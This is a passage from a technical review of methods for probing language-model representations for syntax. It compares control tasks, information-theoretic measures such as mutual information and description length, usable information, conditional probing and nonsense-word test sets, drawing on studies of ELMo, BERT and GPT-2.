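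*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar recommendation. It plots probes' accuracy against their complexity and compares whole curves, because considering only the most accurate or only the simplest probes is misleading. The most accurate probes show little difference between representations on easy tasks. The simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position assigned to the word and 0 everywhere else. By that measure, one-hot vectors would seem to contain more linguistic structure than BERT's representations, even though they encode only the word's identity.

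One of their complexity measures resembles a control task. They shuffle the labels among individual word occurrences, so that a word no longer has a consistent label, and measure how well the probe fits its training data. This measures general memorisation, whereas a control task measures memorisation by word type.

Pimentel and colleagues also found that the difference between contextual and static vectors depends on the task. The two differed little on part-of-speech labelling and on naming the relation between two words already known to be linked, but contextual vectors had a large advantage on full dependency parsing. A strong probe can therefore still reveal the effect of training if the task requires enough information about the rest of the sentence.

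### Being able to memorise and actually memorising

A probe with high control accuracy can memorise a label for most words, but it may not do so on the real task, where a general rule may be easier to learn. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing (2020)* tests for memorisation using the real labels. It splits the training sentences in half at random and trains the probe on one half. It then compares the probe's accuracy on test words that occur only in that half (seen words) with its accuracy on test words that occur only in the other half (unseen words). Because the split is random, seen and unseen words are about equally frequent, so higher accuracy on seen words indicates memorisation.

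The experiment used a transformer trained to translate Czech into English, and the probes predicted parts of speech.

| Vectors and probe | Training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, linear | 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 |
| Static, linear | 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Static, MLP | 30,000 | 98.4 | 94.2 |
| Contextual, linear | 50 | 90.5 | 87.3 |
| Contextual, linear | 30,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
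| Contextual, MLP | 30,000 | 97.7 | 96.1 |

With contextual vectors and the larger training set, the MLP loses only 1.6 points on unseen words and the linear probe loses none. If the ELMo probes behaved similarly, the MLP's control accuracy of 92.8 would greatly overstate how much it memorises when it learns real tags. Using a small training set may not reduce memorisation, since the gap between seen and unseen words is largest with 50 sentences.

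However, this test covers mainly rare words. A word that occurs in n training sentences has a probability of about (1/2)ⁿ of ending up only in the unseen half. That is about 1 in 1,000 for a word in ten sentences, and effectively zero for "the". The common words it misses are the easiest to memorise and make up most of any text.

Control tasks also measure only one kind of memorisation. They cannot detect whether a probe has memorised combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected, because the random labels do not depend on the neighbours. They also cannot detect a general rule that the probe learns from the treebank, such as attaching "the" to the next noun. A probe can therefore have high selectivity even if it learned a good deal of grammar from its own training data.

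A control task with random labels for pairs of adjacent words would come closer to testing Zhang and Bowman's explanation. If a probe could learn those labels much better on Proj0 than on ELMo1, part of its score on Proj0 might well come from memorising word pairs.

### When the representation changes the control score

Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the vectors, because the probe needs to identify the word from its vector to learn a control task. The difference between Proj0 and ELMo2 shows this, although Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task.

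In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2, a transformer that predicts text from left to right. They kept its weights fixed and trained 200 vectors to go in front of the input. GPT-2 then predicted a symbol that stood for the tag, with no classifier on top. They compared this prompting probe with an MLP and a linear probe (logistic regression).

| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
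|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the least selective of the three probes on trained GPT-2, as measured by the control task. With random weights, though, it does barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6. Li and colleagues expected a good probe to fail on an untrained model, so by that standard prompting is the best. They also found that all three probes learn far fewer random tags when GPT-2 is untrained, and concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

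That conclusion is correct, but the low score on untrained GPT-2 is weak evidence that prompting learns little by itself. The 200 vectors can affect the output only through GPT-2's layers, and if those layers are random, the vectors may have no effective way to steer the prediction. With trained layers, the same method learns three quarters of the random tags, so it can learn a lot from its labels. Li and colleagues say that the contrast needs further study.

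The dependence on the representation also undermines a theoretical defence of control tasks. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, express the probe's average loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels T before seeing the representation R, and I(T; R) is the information R provides about them. KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations. If the random labels are independent of R, subtracting this loss from the loss on the control task leaves I(T; R) plus an error term and a constant.

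When each word type has a fixed random tag, the tags are not independent of the representations. Any vector that identifies the word also contains full information about its random tag, so the difference in loss includes a penalty for representations that preserve word identity.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared control tasks with a control that randomises the vectors instead of the labels. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two controls ranged from 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within either control gave correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are weak, so there is little reason to expect the two controls to select the same probe.

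Selectivity can even be negative when vectors preserve word identity. In Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, linear probes predicted a word's depth in the dependency tree and the length of the edge to its head, using vectors from 19 stages in the training of two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Selectivity rose steadily during training but was negative at every stage, because a word's identity is easy to read from the vectors, while depth and edge length depend more on context. A negative value means that the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones, but the model may still have information about the tree.

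In the same study, control scores on all 12 tasks changed very little during training. For many tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, the selectivity curve was almost the raw accuracy curve shifted downwards. Subtracting the control score therefore adds little when comparing stages of one model's training. It matters more when word identity becomes harder to decode, as it does from ELMo1 to ELMo2.

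### Recent versions of the method

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used control tasks much like Hewitt and Liang's on 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Linear probes were again more selective than MLPs. For inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. For lexemes, where the probe must identify "walk" as the base form of "walked", selectivity was close to zero.

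Li and Subramani take the second result as evidence that surface correlations explain most of the high accuracy on lexemes. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task is itself mostly word recognition. In the early layers, where accuracy is between 0.8 and 1, accuracy on the real labels has little room to exceed accuracy on random ones. One would therefore expect near-zero selectivity even if the model does group "walk" with "walked".

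Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer of all seven models, except in Igbo, a language with little training data in those models. They could not use the method for classifying news articles by topic, because it assigns a random label to each word type. Named entities posed a similar problem, since a name can span several words. For both tasks, they used untrained networks as the control instead.

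Researchers can also prevent memorisation by keeping the word types in the training and test data separate. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which tested whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma models encode how often a letter occurs in a word. They split the words 70%–15%–15% into training, validation and test sets, with no word in more than one set. They left out control tasks, since a probe cannot have memorised the answer for a word it has never seen.

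A control task would have little to measure with such a split anyway. Wang and colleagues separated the training and test data this way for probes that predict how likely a word is after one or two given words. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The control probes could not predict the random values of unseen combinations, and their R² was below zero. Subtracting this negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score, although the probe was no better.

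Separating training and test word types is harder for syntax because a dependency probe needs whole sentences, and almost any two sets of English sentences share words like "the" and "of". Testing only on unseen words would leave mostly rare ones. An alternative is to train the probe on half the vocabulary and test it on the other half, using the same kinds of sentences for both. But a contextual vector for a training word can contain information about a neighbouring test word, so the separation is incomplete.

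Even a complete separation would rule out only the probe's reliance on memorised labels. The probe could still generalise from "walked" to "jumped" because their static embeddings are similar. A control representation is therefore necessary to distinguish what a model learned about individual words from what it learned about combining them.

Random labels can also test for shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took vectors from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained a probe to predict whether that answer would be correct. Vectors from earlier positions in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating position alone.

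They therefore used two controls. One gave every position a fixed random label, as a standard control task does for every word type. The other shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any connection between the labels and the individual vectors. On Llama 3.1, the real probe scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and the two control probes scored 0.62 and 0.55.

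The shuffled version would also suit part-of-speech tagging. Shuffling the real tags among all occurrences of "run" would preserve how often it is a noun or a verb, but remove the link between tag and context. The best strategy for a word seen in training would be to guess its most common tag, which was right about 90% of the time in Zhang and Bowman's data. A linear probe on ELMo1, with 97.2% accuracy, would then have a selectivity of roughly 7 points instead of 26. The smaller figure would better estimate how much the probe gains from context, though it would still include whatever the probe learned about context from its own labels.

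## Description length and mutual information as replacements for accuracy

Control tasks and random networks both provide a second accuracy to compare with the first, and the gap between the two depends on the size of the probe and the amount of labelled data. Two papers from 2020 propose measuring in bits instead. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that a probe should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measure description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A random network can encode as much syntax as a trained one when measured by mutual information, but the description length is usually shorter for the trained network.

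### The argument from mutual information

The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T before one has seen any evidence. Four equally likely tags have an entropy of 2 bits. If a word's vector R rules out two of them and leaves the other two equally likely, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the vector has provided 1 bit. Mutual information is the average of this reduction:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

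The argument of Pimentel and colleagues has four steps:

1. What a representation encodes about a property is the mutual information between the two.
2. A language model computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and no computation on a sentence can add information about its syntax.
3. If every word in every sentence gets a different vector, the computation doesn't lose any information either.
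4. So a contextual representation contains exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

Step 2 is a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. For any function f of a sentence S, I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). Step 4 applies it twice, first from the sentence to BERT's vectors and then from the vectors back to the sentence:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The two ends are the same, so all three quantities are equal.

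None of this depends on BERT's training. If a random recurrent network gives different vectors to different sentences, its vectors also have as much mutual information with syntax as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would work out the sentence from the vectors and parse it, so it would do equally well on a trained and a random network. But an average of static word vectors loses the word order, and no probe can recover it.

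The argument also reverses the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's average loss includes the KL term introduced above with control tasks. Because that term is never negative, H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best probe one can train, whatever its size. Hewitt and Liang distinguish between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy" because the two are the same under the mutual-information definition.

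They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language. A control task gives each word type a fixed random tag, so its ideal solution is a lookup table, and choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at lookup. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict tags well, but Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what ELMo had learned, and a table that the probe learns from the treebank is no evidence of that.

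### Do the vectors really preserve the sentence?

Step 3 is an assumption for BERT. Pimentel and colleagues defend it on the grounds that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely. They ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design used in GPT-2 and most current language models, two different prompts have different vectors at their last token with probability 1. This holds both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. For a given pair of prompts, the distance between the two vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights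 that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts, and gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where it is zero. Billions of tests on six trained models also found no two prompts with the same vector.

The proof doesn't cover BERT or recurrent networks, but a random recurrent network can preserve its input. In the toy example above, the digits of the last state listed all the words of the sentence. In a decoder-only model, a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it, so it preserves only that part of the sentence.

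Step 3 is therefore fairly safe, and step 1 is the doubtful one. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the text from the vectors by running candidate words through the model at each position until one reproduces the stored vector. A probe that worked this way would have to include a copy of the language model, so extracting information that is in the vectors can take a great deal of computation.

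### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues compare BERT with a control function c, which simplifies the representation. In their experiments, it replaces each contextual vector with a static vector for the same word. The gain is the information lost in this replacement:

G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

With perfect probes, this quantity would be the information that the rest of the sentence provides about the label once the word is known. It would be the same for every encoder that preserves the sentence, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that we would learn about language rather than about BERT from a perfect probe.

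They measured the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages on two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the vectors of a word and its head, so it only has to predict the relation between them, such as subject or object.

The three controls were fastText, one-hot vectors and a fixed random vector for each word type. With one-hot vectors, the probe learns its own word embeddings. The random vectors contain no context, unlike the output of a random encoder. Each estimate in the main comparisons came from training 50 MLPs of various sizes and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty remained in English.

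| Representation | Part of speech | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 4.48 |
| Fixed random vectors | 0.72 | 1.61 |
| One-hot vectors | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| fastText | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.23 | 0.45 |

BERT's gain over fastText is thus 0.16 bits on parts of speech and 0.55 on dependency labels. Over the random vectors it is 0.48 and 1.16 bits (the published figures use unrounded values). Across the eleven languages, the gains were:

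| BERT's gain over | Part of speech | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | −0.13 to 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Fixed random vectors | 0.27 to 1.01 | 0.63 to 1.68 |

BERT showed a gain over fastText on parts of speech in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline.

This figure understates BERT's contribution because it divides the gain of 0.55 bits by the full 4.48 bits of uncertainty about English dependency labels, most of which word types alone can resolve. FastText left only 1.00 bit unresolved, and BERT removed 55% of that. On English parts of speech, BERT removed 41% of what fastText left.

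The measurements are also far from the theoretical quantities. A true gain cannot be negative, but the measured gain on parts of speech was slightly negative in six languages. All three controls identify the same word, so in theory they contain the same information about its tag. In English, however, they left between 0.39 and 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the tag, a spread twice as large as BERT's gain over fastText.

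Pimentel and colleagues show that the error in the estimated gain is the difference between the two probes' shortfalls from the best possible predictions. The shortfalls probably differ a lot here, because a probe can generalise between similar fastText vectors but not between random ones. The experiment therefore measures how easily a probe can learn from each representation as well as how much information it contains. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

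### Description length

Voita and Titov's measure takes this ease into account. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. This is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give it to him.

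The online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far. They agree on the probe's design, training procedure and random seed in advance, so they get identical weights. Suppose there are n labels of K possible kinds, and the blocks end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

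where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. The first block costs the full log₂ K bits per label because there is no trained probe yet. In the experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%.

For example, given 1,000 labels of four kinds, a probe might predict well after 100 labels with representation A but need 500 with representation B.

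| Labels | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 100 × 2 = 200 bits | 100 × 2 = 200 bits |
| Next 400 | 400 × 0.3 = 120 bits | 400 × 1.5 = 600 bits |
| Last 500 | 500 × 0.3 = 150 bits | 500 × 0.3 = 150 bits |
| Total | 470 bits | 950 bits |

The two probes end up equally accurate, but the code for B is twice as long. If Bob had had the final probe from the start, either code would have taken 1,000 × 0.3 = 300 bits. The remaining 170 bits for A and 650 for B were sent because the probe was still learning, and Voita and Titov interpret them as the bits needed to describe the probe. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the same quantity, the area under the loss curve above the final loss, as a rough estimate of how much structure a network can learn from a dataset. They do this to choose training data rather than to evaluate probes.

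Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and then the labels. Its length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) + the expected cost of the labels under β

where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far training has moved the weights from α. A weight that can be imprecise costs few bits, and the training method removes neurons that are not worth their cost. The online code thus penalises a need for many labels, as Zhang and Bowman did by training probes on 1% and 10% of the data, while the variational code penalises a complex probe.

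### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with these codes. The results below are for ELMo1 and an MLP with two hidden layers of 500 units.

| | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.8 | 92.1 |
| Variational code, kilobits | 84 | 470 |
| Online code, kilobits | 93 | 547 |

The accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. The training data has about 950,000 words, so the variational code is roughly 0.09 bits per word for the real tags and 0.5 for the random ones. In a larger probe that started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, variational training kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

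On ELMo's static layer, this larger probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), although the variational code for the random tags was longer (267 kilobits against 163). Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, and Voita and Titov count these as cases where accuracy is wrong. But a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on context, so a static vector can in fact predict the random tags more accurately.

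The code is longer because Alice has to send a separate random tag for every word type, and the tags have no pattern that would shorten the message. For 1,000 word types and four equally likely tags, this takes 2,000 bits on average, even with a perfect representation. Part of the difference between 84 and 470 kilobits therefore comes from the bits needed to send the random labels, which don't depend on ELMo.

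The differences between layers are more informative. With the 1,000-unit probe, the variational code lengths were:

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 (static) | 163 | 267 |
| ELMo1 | 85 | 470 |
| ELMo2 | 103 | 612 |

The code for random tags grows from layer to layer, which confirms that words become harder to identify. For real tags, ELMo1 has the shorter code of the two LSTM layers, while ELMo2 had the higher selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's results. Which layer has the higher accuracy depends on the random seed, since ELMo1 was ahead by 97.48 to 97.31 with one seed and ELMo2 by 97.48 to 97.38 with another.

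Description length was more stable for real tags than for random tags. Over the ten probe settings, the online code for ELMo1 ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits with real tags and from 477 to 790 with random tags. The code for random tags was longer in every setting, but how much longer still depended on the probe.

### Trained and random encoders in kilobits

Voita and Titov tested the measure on random networks by keeping ELMo's trained static embeddings and replacing all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which gives a control similar to Proj0. The tasks included tagging, naming the type of a given phrase, and naming the relation between two given words. The table shows online code lengths in kilobits for the static layer and the first LSTM layer, with accuracy in brackets.

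| Task | Static layer | Random LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 (91.3) | 294 (95.7) | 192 (97.8) |
| Phrase type | 1,149 (75.9) | 1,081 (77.6) | 570 (86.4) |
| Dependency label | 175 (80.9) | 106 (90.3) | 74 (94.0) |

The trained encoder's code is shorter than the random encoder's by 35% for parts of speech, 47% for phrase types and 30% for dependency labels. Its error rate is also lower, by 49%, 39% and 38% respectively. Voita and Titov present the difference in code length as a large one that accuracy hides, but for parts of speech and dependency labels the relative difference in error rate is larger.

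They also write that the random encoder gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This is true of the first-layer online codes if one measures the gain in compression, which is the code length without any prediction divided by the actual code length. Measured in kilobits saved relative to the static layer, however, the random encoder's gain is 62% of the trained encoder's on parts of speech and 68% on dependency labels. On phrase types it is only 12% with the online code, but 53% with the variational code. Training helps on these tasks under both codes, but the size of the benefit depends on the code.

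The two random layers had nearly identical code lengths on every task, whereas the second layer of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM was about 3 points worse at tagging than the first. The type of random weights may explain the difference, since orthonormal matrices preserve the lengths of vectors and small random weights do not.

These tasks all give the probe the words or phrase to label, so they don't show how many bits training saves in finding the links of a dependency tree.

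Whitney and colleagues criticised online code length for depending on the size of the dataset. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, add that description length grows without limit as data are added. This growth alone doesn't prevent a comparison of code lengths on the same labels, but it does affect their ratio. If the example above had a million labels, A would need 300,170 bits and B 300,650. The difference would still be 480 bits, but B's code would be only 0.2% longer than A's instead of twice as long.

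Compression scores have the same weakness, since they also depend on the size of the dataset. In the example, B's score would rise from 2.1 with 1,000 labels to 6.7 with a million, although the representation and the task are the same. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses compression scores to compare phonological information across languages with datasets of different sizes. Dividing by the uncompressed length corrects for the number of labels, but in a larger dataset the bits needed to learn the task are still spread over more labels.

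### Usable information

The main reply to the argument from mutual information is to reject its first step. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone else until it is decrypted. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any mutual information.

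To define usable information, they fix a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when given R, and H_V(T) is the lowest without R. The usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Suppose the label records whether two random bits differ. A linear probe on the two bits does no better than chance, so the usable information is 0 bits, even though the mutual information with the label is 1 bit. If an encoder adds a third number that is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise, the usable information rises to 1 bit and the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

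Training a language model could make syntax easier to extract in the same way. A trained and a random encoder can therefore have equal mutual information with a parse tree but differ greatly in how much of that information a linear probe can use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) draw this conclusion explicitly in *Conditional probing*. They take the data-processing argument to show that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information, rather than that probing is meaningless.

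This reply is convincing because, by the mutual-information standard, an encrypted document encodes its topic as well as a readable one does, and most researchers who ask whether a model has learned syntax don't mean "encode" in that sense. Pimentel and Cotterell themselves later called the 2020 conclusion unintuitive and revised the framework to account for limited data.

### Conditional probing

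Hewitt and colleagues also changed how to compare a representation with a baseline. The usual method trains a separate probe on each and subtracts the scores, which can mislead if the two contain different information. For example, a representation might encode a word's tag only when the tag is not the usual one for that word. Most words have their usual tag, so a probe would do worse on this representation than on static embeddings. The subtraction would then give a negative result, even though the representation contains exactly the information that static embeddings lack.

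Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline joined to the representation, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their scores is what the representation adds. Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes, using its static layer as the baseline. The table gives the results in bits of usable information.

| Task and method | ELMo1 | ELMo2 |
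|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained tags, separate probes | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fine-grained tags, conditional | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels, separate probes | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Dependency labels, conditional | 1.00 | 0.87 |

ELMo2's disadvantage on tags nearly disappears once the probe also has the static vector. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo1 scores higher at tagging largely because words are easier to identify from it. ELMo1 keeps most of its lead on dependency labels.

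With probes of unlimited capacity, the two methods would agree, because a contextual vector that preserves the sentence contains the identity of the word. They differ here because a linear probe cannot extract all of that information from the upper layers.

The baseline could also be a random recurrent network. Joining ELMo1 to Proj0 would show how much training adds to the syntactic information a probe can extract from random recurrence. Hewitt and colleagues did not run this comparison.

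### Choosing a limit for the probe

Usable information depends on V, the family of probes allowed, so the researcher has to justify the choice. A linear probe and an MLP can produce different results on the same vectors, and the definition doesn't favour either. Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property. They deliberately don't name a correct V, and write that the reasons for choosing one must come from outside the theory. Description length has the same problem, since Alice and Bob must still agree on a kind of probe.

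Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to restrict probes to linear functions. They limit the data instead, measuring how much information a Bayesian learner can extract after N labelled examples. In English tagging, random word vectors slowly approached fastText as N grew, as one would expect if both identify the word. In dependency labelling with very few examples, BERT's vectors gave worse predictions than no vectors at all, because the probe overfitted. But a Bayesian learner needs a prior over the probe's weights, and that choice also needs justifying, because the results depend on it when there are few examples.

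A more specific defence is to model the probe on the part of the network that would use the information. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) modelled their probe on an attention head, the component of a transformer that combines information from different words. The probe scores every possible link between two words and converts the scores into a probability for the whole dependency tree.

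They estimated that an English sentence in their data contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from multilingual BERT. A version that had to score links symmetrically, as the structural probe does, extracted at most 23 bits. The probe could not extract most of the information from an untrained network with BERT's architecture, even though that network's vectors should preserve the sentence just as well. Training evidently put the syntax into a form that an attention head could use.

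This justifies the choice of probe only for studying what an attention head could extract. It doesn't show that BERT's heads do extract it, and none of the trained heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The principle also requires different probes for different models. ELMo has no attention heads, so its probe would have to copy some other component, and its results would not be directly comparable with BERT's.

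## Nonsense sentences and cleaned test sets

Researchers can also keep the model, labels and trained probe fixed and change only the test data. They can break up familiar word pairs or remove items that the probe could label correctly by memorization.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences full of nonsense words and found that trained models' lead over simple baselines shrank. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, removed easily memorised items from standard test sets and found that trained models' lead over random models grew on several tasks.

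### Jabberwocky sentences

In Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", the "slithy toves" gyre and gimble in the wabe. A reader can tell that the toves are doing the gyring without knowing what either word means, because the word order, endings and function words are ordinary English.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell built a test corpus on this principle. They took pronounceable pseudowords from a database made for psychology experiments and added English endings by rule, which gave them 1,361 word types. In the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a collection of parsed web text, they then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random pseudowords of the same fine-grained part of speech, wherever they had one. In their example, "I enjoyed your presentations very much" becomes "I povicated your briticists very much". The parse tree stays the same, so the original annotation is still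 correct.

They trained the probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of 1,398 others. They argue that a probe should do equally well on both versions if it extracts syntax.

This standard is slightly too strict, because English syntax sometimes depends on meaning. In "she ate the pasta with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" modifies "ate", but in "she ate the pasta with a sauce", "with a sauce" modifies "the pasta". If nonsense words replace "ate", "pasta" and the final noun, nothing indicates which tree is right, and even a perfect parser would get some of these edges wrong. Asking people to parse the nonsense sentences would show how much this lowers the best achievable score, but the study doesn't include such a test.

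### The perceptron probe

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used two probes. One was the structural probe, which they scored by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. The other, scored by UUAS, was the perceptron probe, the parser that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had compared with the structural probe in 2020. The two differ only in the loss that they minimise. For the perceptron probe, this is:

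loss = total predicted length of the true tree's edges − total predicted length of the minimum spanning tree

The minimum spanning tree is the shortest by definition, so the loss is never negative. It is zero when no other tree is shorter than the true one.

The Decay0 example with "the old dog barked" shows how the structural and perceptron probes differ. Before B reweighted any coordinates, the shortest tree was the chain, with a total length of 1.79, and the edges of the true tree added up to 2.48, so the perceptron loss was 0.69. Once B had reweighted two coordinates, the true tree was the shortest and the loss was zero, but the predicted distances were still wrong. The errors that the structural probe is trained to reduce, summed over the six pairs of words, were 3.55 before the change and 2.64 after it. Training would stop for the perceptron probe, which only has to place linked words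 near each other and other words far apart. For the structural probe, training would keep adjusting B to fit the distances, even if that made an edge of the predicted tree wrong.

This explains the mixed result of the 2020 comparison, in which the parser mostly did better on UUAS and the structural probe on distance correlation. Hall Maudslay and colleagues also calculated the correlation using distances counted along the edges of each probe's predicted tree. This removed the structural probe's advantage, leaving the parser ahead by an average of 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS, partly because it is established in parsing research.

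One of their reviewers objected that a probe trained to produce trees cannot show whether the trees were in the vectors "organically". They replied that the structural probe is also trained on the same trees, converted into tables of distances.

### Scores on ordinary and nonsense sentences

The study covered the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each with 24 layers, and four baselines:

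- each model's own input vectors, which encode a word and its position
- Fast+Pos, which joins fastText vectors to BERT's position vectors
- Path, the linear chain
- Majority, which for each sentence length uses the tree made of the most frequent edges in the training data

Path and Majority ignore the words, so their scores are the same on both versions of the test set.

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average. Chervenak reports in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron* that BERT fell from 78.9 to 67.1. The other two must therefore have lost an average of about 17 points. All three still beat every baseline on the nonsense sentences, and BERT led Fast+Pos by 20.4 points.

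The results from the structural probe were less favourable. BERT's lead over Majority in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 dropped to 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell correctly describe BERT's loss as a 53% reduction in its lead over Majority, but the correlation itself fell by only 0.041. The percentage is large because Majority, which ignores the words, was already within 0.08 of BERT on ordinary text. With or without nonsense words, a metric that separates BERT so little from a fixed tree isn't a good basis for deciding how much syntax BERT encodes.

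They also argue that undirected trees are few enough for a probe to benefit from knowing the common ones. A five-word sentence has 125 possible undirected trees, but just over a billion if the probe must also give each edge a direction and one of 36 labels.

### Lost meaning or unfamiliar words?

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had been relying partly on meaning. They draw no conclusion about the language models, and acknowledge that the fall in performance may reflect a weakness of the probes. But replacing real words with nonsense words also removes things other than meaning.

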